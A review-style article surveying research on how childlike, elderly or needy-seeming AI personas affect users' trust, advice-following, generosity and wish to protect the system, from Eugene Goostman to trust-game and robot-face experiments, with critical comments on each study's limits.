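# How Age and Vulnerability Cues in AI Personas Affect User Deference and Protectiveness

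## What age and vulnerability cues are and why people might respond to them

Designers of chatbots, voice assistants and robots decide how old a system seems and whether it seems to need looking after. Those decisions may affect whether people follow its advice, confide in it, help it, spend money on it or mind switching it off. In a well-known early case, the makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. It won a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. In this kind of test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

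According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), Goostman convinced 33% of the 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained the choice of age by saying that a boy can claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Wrong answers and clumsy sentences that might give away a machine posing as an adult look normal from a teenager writing in a foreign language.

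The conversations give weaker support than the announcement does for the idea that the age cue worked. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints the ten conversations behind the 33% figure. Six judges marked the program as human and four marked it "unsure", which the organisers also counted as a success. Counting only the six lowers the figure to 20%. The program gave its age in only one of the ten conversations, and another contains a joke about asking little boys tricky questions. Of the six judges who took it for a human, two guessed a teenager and two an adult. Warwick and Shah attribute the result to several tactics, including having a character at all, answering the judge with stock questions and making the odd spelling mistake. So although the case is good evidence of what a designer wanted from an age cue, it is rather poor evidence that the cue had that effect.

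Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, disputed that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he objected that Alan Turing had offered 30% as a forecast for the year 2000, not as a pass mark, and that the makers had bent the rules by inventing a 13-year-old Ukrainian, whose limited conversation nobody would question. He also pointed to a precedent, PARRY, a 1972 chatbot that posed as a person with schizophrenia. Veselov and Shanahan agree about how the persona works but disagree about whether it is fair.

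Language models have since done far better at the same game, again with a youthful character. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges choose which of two partners was the human, with no "unsure" option. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its instructions described a young, introverted character who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without the character. It is unclear how much of this large difference comes from the character's youth, because the same instructions also gave it slang and an introverted personality. Jones and Bergen chose this character because its instructions did best of five sets in a pilot study.

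### Two cues that are easy to confuse

A system's persona is the character it presents through its face, body, voice, name, stated age and way of talking. An age cue is any feature that makes the system seem childlike, adult or old. A vulnerability cue is any feature or statement that makes it seem weak, needy, frightened, hurt or dependent on the user, whatever its apparent age.

Users can respond with deference, which means accepting a system's advice or requests because of who it seems to be. They can also respond with protectiveness, which means wanting to help, care for or spare the system, or acting on that wish. Some researchers measure what people do and others measure what people say they would do, and the results can differ.

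Real children are mostly both young and in need of care, so it is natural to run the two cues together. Designed characters can separate them:

| | Does not seem needy | Seems needy |
|---|---|---|
| **Childlike** | Eugene Goostman, a cheeky 13-year-old who asks for no help | A round plush egg with a cracked shell and a bandage |
| **Adult** | A banking or careers robot that looks like a competent grown-up | PARRY, posing as a person with schizophrenia |

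Fraade-Blanar designed the egg for the toy company Squishable and, in *'It's So Cute I'm Gonna Die!'*, calls it shockingly manipulative. It sold badly, and Fraade-Blanar guesses that such a blatant appeal makes buyers suspicious. But the same company makes plush burritos with a bite taken out, and Fraade-Blanar thinks the damage adds to their charm. One toy-maker's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests that making a cute object look hurt won't always strengthen people's response to it.

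Experimenters rarely test all four cells of the table. Many make a face more or less babyish without varying need. Others tell people that a robot can feel pain without changing its apparent age. Some change both cues together, as when a robot with a child's voice begs to stay switched on, so a difference in people's behaviour could come from either one. Knowing which cue is responsible matters because a developer could keep the childlike voice and drop the begging, or the reverse.

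### Baby schema

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of infant-like features, which he called the baby schema, triggers an urge to care in whoever sees them. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his list from the German: a relatively large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and springy surface and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Most later researchers also include a small nose and mouth, which appear in Lorenz's drawings but not on his list.

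A person sees the features, finds the thing cute, and wants to look after it. Lorenz thought this response was inborn, and that the thing didn't have to be a human baby, or even young, to trigger it. His famous drawing compares a human child with a man, and adult animals that people find lovable (a jerboa, a Pekinese and a robin) with adult animals that they don't (a hare, a hound and a golden oriole).

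Early tests used line drawings or correlated the features of real infants with ratings of their cuteness. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, ran the first controlled test on photographs. They measured 40 infant faces on face width and five proportions, such as eye width relative to face width. Then they used software to make a more babyish and a less babyish version of each of 17 infant faces, keeping every measurement within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked normal. With the originals, this made 51 pictures. The team recruited 122 students and analysed the answers of 106. One group rated how cute each infant was, and another rated how much they would like to take care of it. Both groups used a five-point scale and had four seconds per picture.

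The students found the more babyish versions of an infant's face cuter, and women and men did not differ. Women also wanted to care for the exaggerated faces more than for the originals, while men rated those two about the same. Both sexes wanted to care for the least babyish faces least. Because each infant appeared in all three versions, hair or eye colour cannot explain the result. However, the students only rated photographs, so the study did not measure whether they would actually provide care.

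The response to babyish features extends to manufactured objects. In *Isn't It Cute* (2011), by Miesler, Leder and Herrmann, 57 people viewed the fronts of cars, some of which had been altered to look more babyish, for example by enlarging the headlights. Cuteness ratings and facial muscle recordings both suggested that people reacted more warmly to the altered cars, and this reaction persisted on a second viewing.

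Kawaguchi and Waller are sceptical about much of the rest. Eye size alone correlates poorly with cuteness, so the arrangement of the whole face probably matters more than any one part. The evidence that the response is inborn is mixed. Babies of three and a half and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant ones, and estimates of when children start to prefer infants differ by years. Brain studies also conflict. One team found that more babyish faces produced more activity in a reward area in young women without children, but another found no such difference in mothers.

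They also complain that researchers use "baby schema" in two senses. Some mean infants rather than adults, while others mean how strongly something, even an adult or a car, shows certain infant-like features. Comparing a child avatar with an adult one therefore tests something different from comparing a cute avatar with a plainer one, even if both papers have "baby schema" in the title.

Lorenz's account implies that users should feel more tenderly towards an AI persona with a big head, a round face and large eyes, and should be readier to look after it, but the account doesn't address whether they will take its advice. Fraade-Blanar doubts even the prediction about care, because babies are cutest between about ten months and three years, when their need for care has begun to ease and their need for company is greatest. If that is right, a cute persona would mainly make people want to interact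 with it. They might talk to it for longer without feeling responsible for it.

### Childlike traits in grown-up faces

The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz started from the observation that people treat some adults a little like children. *Social Psychological Face Perception* (Zebrowitz and Montepare, 2008) reviews evidence that adults with large eyes, round faces and small chins strike others as naive, submissive, weak, warm and honest. The explanation is mainly evolutionary. Failing to respond to a real baby does more harm than fussing over something that only resembles one, so people err on the side of responding as if to a baby. When they respond this way to an adult, they also assume the adult has childlike traits. In support of this, a computer measure of how closely an adult's face resembles a baby's predicts how childlike people judge that adult's character to be.

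The consequences are mixed for the person with the face. Employers pass over baby-faced people for leadership and for mentally demanding work, and favour them for jobs that call for a pleasant manner. Courts are more likely to clear them of intentional crimes and more likely to find them at fault for negligence. There is evidence of extra help too: Glocker and colleagues cite an experiment in which adult faces with enlarged eyes and lips drew more helping behaviour than mature ones. (*Do Babyfaced Adults Receive More Help?* also considers a rival explanation for such results, on which immature features work as signals of low status that invite approach. The predictions come out the same.)

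The assumptions are often false. In one long-running sample, baby-faced boys did better at school and were more quarrelsome and hostile than their mature-faced peers. Zebrowitz and Montepare suspect that some of these boys were reacting against what people expected of them. An AI persona's face is even less informative, because a designer can put a round-eyed or a stern avatar on the same model without changing its answers.

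Zebrowitz's account has more implications for deference than Lorenz's. If users attribute to a childlike system all the traits that people attribute to the baby-faced, they should like it, think it honest, and doubt its ability. The court findings hint that users might rarely suspect such a system of working against them but readily believe that it has made a mistake. A childlike persona would therefore be only partly useful to a developer who wanted users to forgive mistakes, since people seem to blame the baby-faced for carelessness.

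It is less certain how well the bundle holds across cultures. Zebrowitz and Montepare report cross-cultural agreement in impressions of baby-faced people, but *What's in the Chinese Babyface?* fairly criticizes the few cross-cultural studies for concentrating on finding similarities.

### Warmth and competence

A more general theory says that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth covers good intentions, such as friendliness, trustworthiness and harmlessness, while competence covers abilities such as intelligence and skill. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) summarises research showing that babyish cues tend to raise perceived warmth and sometimes lower perceived competence.

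Zhang and Liu's own experiments are useful because they vary babyishness without suggesting that the person needs help. In one, 205 Chinese university students read about a railway worker who could divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Half the students read that the worker was named Liu Guo, and the other half that he was named Liu Guoguo, a doubled form that sounds childlike in Chinese. Students rated Liu Guoguo as less likely to divert the trolley, by about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Further experiments found the same pattern for baby-faced people and for cute AI avatars. The experiments don't show why. Zhang and Liu say that students may have expected Liu Guoguo to be gentle, or may just have expected him to be indecisive.

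Seen this way, the effect of a childlike persona should depend on what the user wants from the system. Childlike cues should help when someone wants a sympathetic listener, because that person needs to believe that the system means well. They should hurt when someone is choosing a mortgage and needs to believe that the system knows about mortgages.

Deference includes agreeing to requests as well as following advice, and age cues could affect the two differently. A user might ignore a childlike assistant's pension advice but still agree when it asks for five more minutes of conversation. Refusing the request feels unkind, and agreeing to it doesn't require trusting the assistant's judgement.

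### Whether social habits carry over to machines

Findings about faces and names apply to software only if people treat software somewhat as they treat each other. In a 1996 book, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that they do, and that people apply social rules to machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They called this the media equation. In their account, a machine that shows a face, uses language or takes turns in a conversation triggers habits that people formed with other people, before they stop to think that it is a program.

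The media equation is a stronger claim than the Goostman case can support. A judge who made allowances for Goostman may have believed they were talking to a boy, whereas a user of an openly labelled chatbot has been told it is a machine. If the media equation holds, that user will still make some of the same allowances, and the label alone will not remove the effect of an age cue.

The strict form of the claim is too strong. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. People cooperated less when they were told that their partner was a machine, regardless of what the partner did. Zhang and Liu also note that people are reluctant to hand moral decisions to AI. These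 objections don't rule out a weaker version, in which an age or vulnerability cue might push people in the same direction for a machine as for a person, but from a different starting point and perhaps less far.

### Feeling, acting and two games with money

Oudah and colleagues also ran experiments, which come closest to showing why protection and deference might move in opposite directions. They built on work by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that people judge minds on two scales, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People rate adults high on both. They see children as having moderate experience but limited agency, and machines as having some agency but almost no experience.

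The team hypothesised that each scale governs a different behaviour, since generosity makes sense only if the recipient can feel the benefit, and reliance only if the other party can act. They measured generosity with the dictator game, in which a player receives some money and decides how much to give a partner who has no say. The partner gives nothing back, so the gift is a rough measure of altruism. They measured trust with the trust game, in which any money the player sends is tripled before it reaches the partner, who then decides how much to return. A player who expects a fair split should send everything, and one who expects nothing back should send nothing.

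In the main experiment, 730 people in the United States played both games with partners they knew were robots. Each bot had one of six faces, ranging from plainly mechanical to fully human, and afterwards the players rated how much each seemed able to feel (experience) and to act (agency). Players gave more in the dictator game to bots they rated higher on experience, and these ratings accounted for 91% of the variation between faces. They transferred more in the trust game to bots they rated higher on agency, which accounted for 65%. These percentages are based on averages for six faces, so they overstate how well the ratings would predict an individual player's choices. Players also sent more than half their money in the trust game to every bot except one with an eerie, not-quite-human face. That is more than people usually send to other humans, which is further evidence against the strict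 media equation.

Attractiveness alone might have produced these patterns, so Oudah and colleagues recruited 150 new players and varied the wording used to describe the robot. They told players in one sentence whether the robot could feel pain, and in another whether it could plan actions and exercise self-control. Players gave more to robots described as able to feel pain, and placed more trust in robots described as able to plan and control themselves. Neither effect depended on the other description. With these descriptions on the screen, which of two faces the robot had no longer made a detectable difference.

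The robot that feels pain but cannot plan has a profile close to the one people assign to children. People gave it more than they gave an unfeeling robot, but entrusted it with less than they entrusted to a robot that could plan. If a childlike persona leads people to see a machine in this way, they should therefore protect it more and defer to it less. Oudah and colleagues similarly suggest that firms building robots for banking, customer care or career advice consider making them look like human adults, since people credit adults with more agency than children.

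That inference is limited because no bot in these experiments was a child. The sentence about pain is a cue to vulnerability, not age, so it supports the "needy" column of the table better than the "childlike" row. Sending money to a partner who may return it also differs from following medical or financial advice, where the user also has to judge whether the adviser knows the subject. Still, the change of wording is the strongest causal evidence among these accounts that one cue can raise generosity without raising trust. It also suggests that a chatbot's statements about itself could matter more than the picture beside its name.

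### What an elderly persona might do

Responses to an old character are harder to predict than responses to a childlike one, because old age can suggest both long experience and frailty. Users should defer more to a character that seems experienced, at least on subjects where experience counts, but defer less to one that seems frail and perhaps feel more protective of it.

Research on faces suggests that people associate old age with frailty. Zebrowitz and Montepare report that people often judge older faces as less healthy, less mentally able and less powerful than younger ones. Part of the reason seems to be that ageing makes a face resemble faces that signal poor health. But people also judge older faces as less sociable and less warm. An elderly avatar might therefore lose some deference without gaining the tenderness that a babyish one would get.

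Faces are only part of a persona, though, and a chatbot may not have a face. The mind-perception results suggest a way to separate the two associations. If deference depends on seeming able to plan and act, users should still defer to an old character who speaks precisely and remembers what they said last week, but an old character who forgets things and asks for help should lose that deference and draw some protectiveness. Testing whether age itself has an effect would require comparing both characters with younger ones who speak, remember and forget in the same way.

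## Ratings of robot and avatar faces

The easiest way to study an age cue is to show people pictures and ask what they think of them. A volunteer can rate fifty robots in half an hour, and the researcher doesn't need any physical robots. Typical questions are how cute or trustworthy a robot looks, how much the volunteer would like to take care of it, and how likely they would be to buy it (purchase intention).

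Some researchers gather pictures of existing robots and check whether the younger-looking or cuter ones also score higher on trust or care. This covers a wide range of designs, but existing robots differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the ratings. Others alter a feature of a single face, such as the size of the eyes, and compare ratings of the versions. If the ratings differ, the alteration probably caused the difference, at least for that face.

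### Younger-looking robots and the wish to care

In *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) had volunteers rate all 251 pictures in ABOT, a database of robots with some human features. Each volunteer rated one of five batches of pictures. In one online survey, 156 people rated how cute each robot was and how strongly it made them feel each of nine emotions, such as delighted, sympathetic or disturbed. In a second survey, 152 people from a separate pool rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. Every scale ran from 1 to 7. The team took ratings of the robots' apparent ages from an earlier project.

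The younger a robot looked, the cuter people found it (r = −0.64 between apparent age and cuteness). The cuter a robot was, the more people wanted to care for it (r = 0.77). Separate groups rated cuteness and the desire to care, which makes the second correlation more convincing. Someone who has just called a robot cute may feel they ought to say they would care for it, but that can't explain agreement between two groups. Pressure to be consistent might explain part of the even higher correlation between cuteness and positive feelings (r = 0.94), because the same people gave both ratings.

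A robot's cuteness had no detectable relationship with how human it looked (r = −0.10) or with how masculine or feminine it looked. Robots with faces were slightly cuter (r = 0.24). So a designer can apparently make a robot cute without making it look much like a person.

Perugia and colleagues don't report the correlation between apparent age and the wish to care. They found that younger-looking robots were rated cuter and that people had a stronger wish to care for cuter robots, but these two correlations are mathematically compatible with almost any strength of link between age and care, from practically none to nearly perfect. A robot might therefore look young without being one that people want to look after.

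The team also tested why people want to care for cute robots. They used a mediation model, a statistical method that here separated the part of the link between cuteness and care that ran through people's feelings from the part that didn't. Of a total effect of 0.62, 0.27 ran through an increase in positive feelings and 0.14 through a reduction in negative ones, so emotion accounted for about two thirds of the effect in this model. The remaining 0.21 was a direct link between cuteness and care.

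That split depends on the model having the right direction for each effect. The model contained every possible path between its four variables, so it would have fitted any set of ratings perfectly, and its fit is no evidence that those directions are right. Some other property, such as a friendly posture, could make a robot seem cute, pleasant and worth protecting. Perugia and colleagues call for experiments that deliberately alter cuteness.

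All these figures are based on each robot's average rating, but individual raters disagreed a lot. Only about 22% of the variation in individual cuteness ratings came from differences between robots that raters agreed on. With around thirty raters per picture, the disagreements mostly cancel out, so the averages are reliable. A company could therefore predict fairly well which of two robots the public will find cuter, but would be poor at predicting whether a particular customer will agree.

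Some of the disagreement is systematic. People reported a stronger wish to care if they were older, scored higher on empathic concern (feeling for others in trouble), or tended to credit machines with minds and intentions. Women and men did not differ in their wish to care. Women found the robots cuter than men did, but that difference disappeared once the team took empathic concern into account. Glocker's study of infant photographs also found no overall gender difference in the wish to care, although cuteness influenced women's wish to care more than men's.

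Perugia and colleagues worry about children and people with dementia, who are more inclined to see minds in machines and less aware of what a robot can do. They did not survey either group, so their concern is an extrapolation, though a sensible one.

### Altering a robot's face

Experiments with altered faces mostly measure trust, and in several of them participants trusted babyish features more. In *The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots*, Song, Luximon and Luximon (2021) varied the size and position of a robot's eyes and mouth in an experiment with 270 people. Participants rated robots with large eyes, and with eyes and mouth in intermediate positions, as highly trustworthy. In *When Trustworthiness Meets Face*, 211 people each saw one of six robot faces. They trusted round eyes more than narrow ones, and an upturned or neutral mouth more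 than a downturned one. The mouth result probably has little to do with age, since a downturned mouth makes people of any age look less friendly.

Baby-schema features did not increase trust in every experiment. Perugia and colleagues describe one by Berque and colleagues in which people judged robots with these features to be cuter, less intimidating and more approachable than other designs, but no more trustworthy.

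Even where babyish features raise trust, the gain can be small. In a 2023 experiment that Perugia and colleagues also review, Chen and Jia took photographs of five real robots and made a more babyish and a less babyish version of each, changing the facial proportions by between 5% and 20%. They collected 175 valid questionnaires covering all 15 pictures. The more babyish versions averaged 4.82 for trustworthiness and the less babyish ones 4.68. The gap between the most trusted robot, Pepper (5.21), and the least trusted, RoboThespian (4.46), was about five times as large. (Chen and Jia describe a scale from 1 to 5, but some of their averages are above 5, so the true range is unclear.) A manufacturer who wants a trustworthy-looking robot would gain more from choosing a good basic design than from making the face more babyish.

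The same experiment suggests that a robot's face can be made too babyish. Making Pepper more babyish raised its trust score from 5.17 to 5.54. The same change lowered the score of Flobi, a robot head that its designers had already modelled on a little girl, from 4.61 to 4.29, and people also found it less cute. Chen and Jia suspect that exaggeration is safe on an abstract face like Pepper's but unsettling on one that already resembles a real child, much as people find almost-human faces eerie. Five robots are too few to establish this, and only Flobi clearly got worse, but the result is a reason to doubt advice that simply says to add more baby schema.

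Face width is harder to interpret. In *The Face of Trust*, Song and Luximon (2021) showed each of 240 people one of six drawings of a robot with a narrow, square or wide face and either rounded or rectangular edges. Trust rose from 5.36 for the narrow face to 6.18 for the wide one on a nine-point scale, and purchase intention rose from 4.17 to 5.31. Rounding the edges made no difference to either.

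Song and Luximon favor dominance as the explanation for the wide-faced robot's higher ratings. People tend to see wide-faced humans as dominant and less trustworthy, but they may like a dominant-looking possession because owning it makes them feel powerful. Cuteness is another possible explanation, since a wide face is part of the baby schema. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the questionnaire measured neither cuteness nor dominance. The ability ratings fit the dominance explanation a little better. People thought the wide-faced robot was more capable as well as kinder and more honest, whereas research on baby-faced adults suggests that a babyish face would make it seem somewhat less capable.

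The most elaborate of these experiments, *The Trusted Caregiver* (Hu, 2024), tested 162 older people, with an average age of 69. Hu started with a computer model of a girl aged four to six and varied six features of the eyes and mouth, with three settings for each, to produce 729 different faces. Each person rated nine faces, so only two people rated any given face. The analysis therefore depends on pooling ratings across faces that share a feature.

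The results match the baby schema only in part:

| Feature | Typical of infants | What Hu's raters trusted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth size | Small | Small (5.49 out of 7, against about 5.04 for medium and large) |
| Eye size | Large | No reliable difference |
| Distance between the eyes | Close together | Far apart (5.38, against 5.07 for close together) |

Hu varied eye size only between 21% and 25% of the width of the face, a difference that isn't very noticeable, so the eye result doesn't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues. Hu describes a mouth at 74% of the face's height as the most trusted position in one passage and the least trusted in another. The measurements of the recommended "best" face also differ between the abstract and the results, so designers shouldn't copy it.

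In a follow-up, another 36 people rated the most trusted faces as much more babyish than the least trusted ones (5.07 against 2.66 out of 7), which supports a link between babyishness and trust. But every face was a young girl's, so the experiment did not test whether older people would trust a child avatar more than an adult one. The results are also hard to apply to software. More than a third of the main group had never used a mobile phone, and to keep the questions simple, they were asked whether "the girl" looked sincere or reliable. Many participants may have been judging a picture of a girl rather than a machine that might give them advice.

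### Conversation, advice and purchases

For a developer, whether people want a cute system for a particular job is a more useful question than how trustworthy it seems in general, which is vague. In a series of experiments by Guo and colleagues, summarised by Perugia and colleagues, cuteness made people more willing to interact with a service robot that offered entertainment or friendly conversation, but had no effect when the robot offered financial advice or car repairs. Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that people expected to enjoy dealing with a cute robot, and enjoyment matters more in conversation than in car repair.

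This agrees with half of what theories of warmth and competence would predict. Cuteness helped where people wanted company, as expected. But if it also made a robot seem incompetent, it should have put people off the financial adviser, and it did not. For serious advice, a cute face seems to make little difference, at least to whether people say they would be willing to start.

Cuteness seems to play a bigger role in surveys about buying. In *The cuter, the better?*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed 284 Chinese voice-assistant users an advertisement in which an assistant called Xiaoxin welcomes its owner home and plays a birthday song. Xiaoxin was a plain speaker, a speaker with two round eyes or a cat with ears, depending on the group. The cat got the highest cuteness ratings and the plain speaker the lowest. People who rated their version cuter reported a stronger intention to buy it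 (r = 0.57).

The purchasing result is only a correlation, even though participants were randomly assigned to the designs. From the figures Yu and colleagues give, the three designs accounted for about 4% of the variation in cuteness ratings, and nearly all the rest was between people looking at the same device. Somebody who liked the advertisement could have given Xiaoxin high marks for everything, including cuteness. Yu and colleagues don't report whether people who saw the cat were more willing to buy than people who saw the plain speaker, a comparison that would settle the matter.

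Yu and colleagues' finding about risk has the same weakness but is still useful. Among people who thought the assistant was likely to fail at its tasks, cuteness did less to create a sense of company, and so did less to encourage buying. They suggest that worried customers may read cuteness as a sign of poor ability. That would fit the idea that cuteness counts for less when performance matters, although the survey didn't measure how competent Xiaoxin seemed.

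In *The role of cuteness on consumer attachment to artificial intelligence agents*, Yim, Cui and Walsh (2023) come closest to measuring deference. They surveyed people who already used AI agents. Users who found their agent cute, whether in a babyish or a playful way, were more attached to it, apparently because they trusted its good intentions. Attached users said they used the agent more and were more likely to buy what it recommended.

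If cuteness produces this chain, it could matter more than the null result for financial advice suggests. A cute face might not win over a new user who wants help with a pension, but it could still build an attachment that later makes the same person receptive to a recommendation. However, the survey did not manipulate cuteness, so the order could easily be the reverse, and people who have grown fond of an assistant may come to see it as cute. To tell which comes first, researchers would need to give new users either a cute or a plain version of the same agent and record what they bought over several months.

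### What people expect a cute avatar to decide

Appearance can also change what people think a system will do. In Zhang and Liu's trolley experiment, students predicted whether a railway worker would sacrifice one person to save five. Zhang and Liu repeated it with human faces in place of the names, and then with AI avatars. The three experiments had 858 participants in total.

In the avatar experiment, 346 students saw either a cute avatar or a less cute one in the control room and estimated how likely it was to divert the trolley, sacrificing the one person. The average estimate was 62.8% for the cute avatar and 71.8% for the less cute one, after adjusting for what the students said they would do themselves. The gap was a little larger with photographs of human faces, where the estimates were 55.1% for a baby-faced person and 67.9% for a mature-faced one.

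Students rated the cute avatar as warmer, but this can't explain why they thought it less likely to divert the trolley and kill someone, because students who saw more warmth in an avatar expected it to be *more* likely to do so. The cute avatar also seemed less serious, which might explain the difference, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Students did not reliably see it as less competent or less expert. Together with the results on wide robot faces and financial advice, this makes it doubtful that the competence penalty people impose on baby-faced adults extends to machines, or at least that it is large enough for these studies to detect.

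As with the childlike name, the students may just have expected the cute avatar to be indecisive. Zhang and Liu didn't ask how old the avatars seemed, so it's unclear whether youth or cuteness mattered. They also didn't check whether students pictured an AI making the decision or a person operating the avatar. The experiment used only one dilemma, with a still picture and no conversation. The result is good evidence that a picture can shift a prediction by nine points in this setting, but it is too narrow to conclude that patients expect a cute medical chatbot to be reluctant to recommend surgery.

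### From ratings to behaviour

Ratings have no practical consequences for the rater, since a person who clicks 7 for "I would like to take care of this robot" doesn't have to take care of it, and one who wrongly rates a face as trustworthy loses no money, as they could in a trust game. Song and Luximon acknowledge that purchase intentions often don't lead to purchases, and planned a field experiment to test this. Their volunteers also had little experience to base their answers on, since 70% of them had never interacted with a robot.

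First impressions may also fade. Perugia and colleagues cite research by Maeiro and colleagues on service robots in the travel industry, in which cuteness affected people's initial interest but not their acceptance of the robots. Acceptance depended on whether people found the robot useful and expected it to perform well. Perugia and colleagues also mention Jibo and Kuri, two cute home robots that failed commercially. These cases show that cuteness wasn't enough to keep the products on sale, but not that customers tired of it, since products can fail for many reasons.

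Still pictures may also make the effect look too small, because they leave out a robot's size, voice and movement, any of which could make it seem younger or more helpless than its face does. Feng and colleagues filmed volunteers handling plush robots and found some evidence of this, with more caregiving when the robots had a babyish form and voice.

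## Experiments on following advice and risking money

People who act on a system's advice, unlike people who only rate its face, can lose money, time or a correct answer. Some experiments measure real compliance, in which people do what a system recommends or asks, while others measure intended compliance, in which people only say they would. Researchers have measured real compliance with short robots and with robots in charge, and something close to it with round-eyed robots. The experiments comparing older and younger personas measured only stated intentions or ratings.

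A much-cited early experiment also measured intentions. In 2006 Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler had a robot give people health advice. The robot's head shape and voice affected how willing people were to follow the advice. Head shape is part of the baby schema, so a childlike look might influence deference as well as liking. But head shape and voice can suggest a robot's sex as well as its age, and people who are willing to follow health advice don't always do so.

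### Babyish eyes in a money game

Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, had people stake tokens in a trust game with a robot whose face changed between rounds. The robot, Furhat, is a head with an animated face that is projected from behind onto a translucent mask and can be changed in seconds. Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield, with an average age of 25, sat opposite the robot and played one round with each of eight faces. The faces covered every combination of small or large eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows.

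As in the experiments by Oudah and colleagues, the game multiplies a player's stake before the partner decides how much to return. If the game triples the stake, a player who starts with 10 tokens and sends 6 keeps 4, and the partner receives 18. The player finishes with 13 tokens if the partner returns half, but only 4 if the partner returns nothing. With tripling, the player gains from sending tokens only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives, so a larger stake suggests that the player expects better treatment.

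Players staked more on round-eyed faces than on narrow-eyed ones (p = 0.001). Barrow and Moore don't report the average stakes, but their test statistics imply that eye shape accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The players also rated each face's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, giving round-eyed faces an average of about 4.3 and narrow-eyed faces about 3.7. Larger eyes had no detectable effect on the stakes (p = 0.44) or the average rating. Thin eyebrows, another babyish feature, raised the ratings slightly, though not quite significantly, and had no clear effect on the stakes.

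The effect of round eyes is weak support for the idea that a babyish robot persuades people to take risks. Large eyes, the best-known part of the baby schema, had no effect. Their design may explain this, since some players described them as "alien in appearance". Barrow and Moore suggest that round eyes worked because a greater eye area makes a face more attractive, but then the large eyes should have worked too. They also didn't ask anyone how old the faces looked, so round eyes may have made the robot seem younger or just friendlier.

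It is also unclear how much the players felt they had at stake. To encourage them to take the game seriously, Barrow and Moore entered them in a draw for two £25 vouchers, but they don't say whether a player's tokens affected the chance of winning. Players never found out what any robot gave back. This stopped one result from influencing the next bet, but it also means the game measured only first impressions.

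A larger stake may not be a sign of trust either, because someone who finds a robot endearing might send it tokens as a gift. Oudah and colleagues could separate the two motives because their players also played a pure giving game, which Barrow and Moore's did not. The Sheffield players did rate the round-eyed faces as more trustworthy, which makes generosity a less likely explanation, but generosity could still account for part of the difference.

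### Older voices

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) planned to compare synthetic voices that sounded like people in their twenties, forties and sixties. They created the voices by varying pitch and speed in Microsoft's speech software. Listeners in pilot studies had trouble telling the age of the oldest voices, so the team used only the young and middle-aged ones.

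In the main experiment, 335 online participants imagined using a voice assistant to shop for household products such as hand soap. The assistant read them customer reviews lasting about 15 seconds each, and each participant heard only one type of voice. After each review, they rated how likely they were to buy the product, and at the end they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was. Because nobody bought anything, the experiment measured only whether people intended to comply.

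In Pias and colleagues' study, listeners found the middle-aged female voice less persuasive than the middle-aged male one, by 0.67 points, and less persuasive than the younger female one, by 0.63 points. Both gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The paper lists no significant difference between middle-aged and younger men, though some listeners described the middle-aged men as knowledgeable. One commented, "It sounded like he had been doing this for a while." So sounding older made a female voice less persuasive, but it's not clear that it helped a male one. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that middle-aged male voices and younger female voices are the most persuasive.

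The age and gender of the voice had no significant direct effect on how likely people said they were to follow a review. Pias and colleagues report an indirect effect: the voice changed how persuasive people found it, and persuasiveness predicted what they said they would buy. The link from voice to persuasiveness is causal because the experimenters controlled the voice. The link from persuasiveness to buying is only a correlation between two answers from the same person, and a tendency to agree with everything would also produce it.

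Medical advice gives people more reason to care whether the adviser knows the subject. For the doctoral dissertation *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (2024), Goodman recruited 77 adults aged 18 to 29 and 73 aged 65 to 78. They read about fictional patients, each with three possible diagnoses, one calling for emergency care, one for an appointment and one for self-care at home. A voice assistant then picked a diagnosis and recommended what to do. Participants rated how likely they would be to rely on each recommendation and, after six cases with the same voice, how much they trusted it. Everyone heard four voices, which were younger and older versions of a male and a female voice.

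Goodman made each older version from the same stock voice as the younger one, with slower speech, a lower pitch and a slight wobble. This is a good control because the two voices were otherwise identical. But listeners put the "older" man at 43 on average and the "older" woman at 39, compared with 34 and 32 for the younger versions. Hardly anyone guessed that any of the voices was 65 or over. Both teams had intended to study old age but ended up studying early middle age.

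The effects were small and didn't consistently favour the older voices. After adjustment for participants' general level of trust, the younger male voice scored 3.29 for trust and the older one 3.18, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The younger male voice also scored higher on intended reliance, with 5.92 out of 7 against 5.66. Of the female voices, the older one scored slightly higher on both measures. The choice of voice explained 2% of the variation in trust and 2% in reliance.

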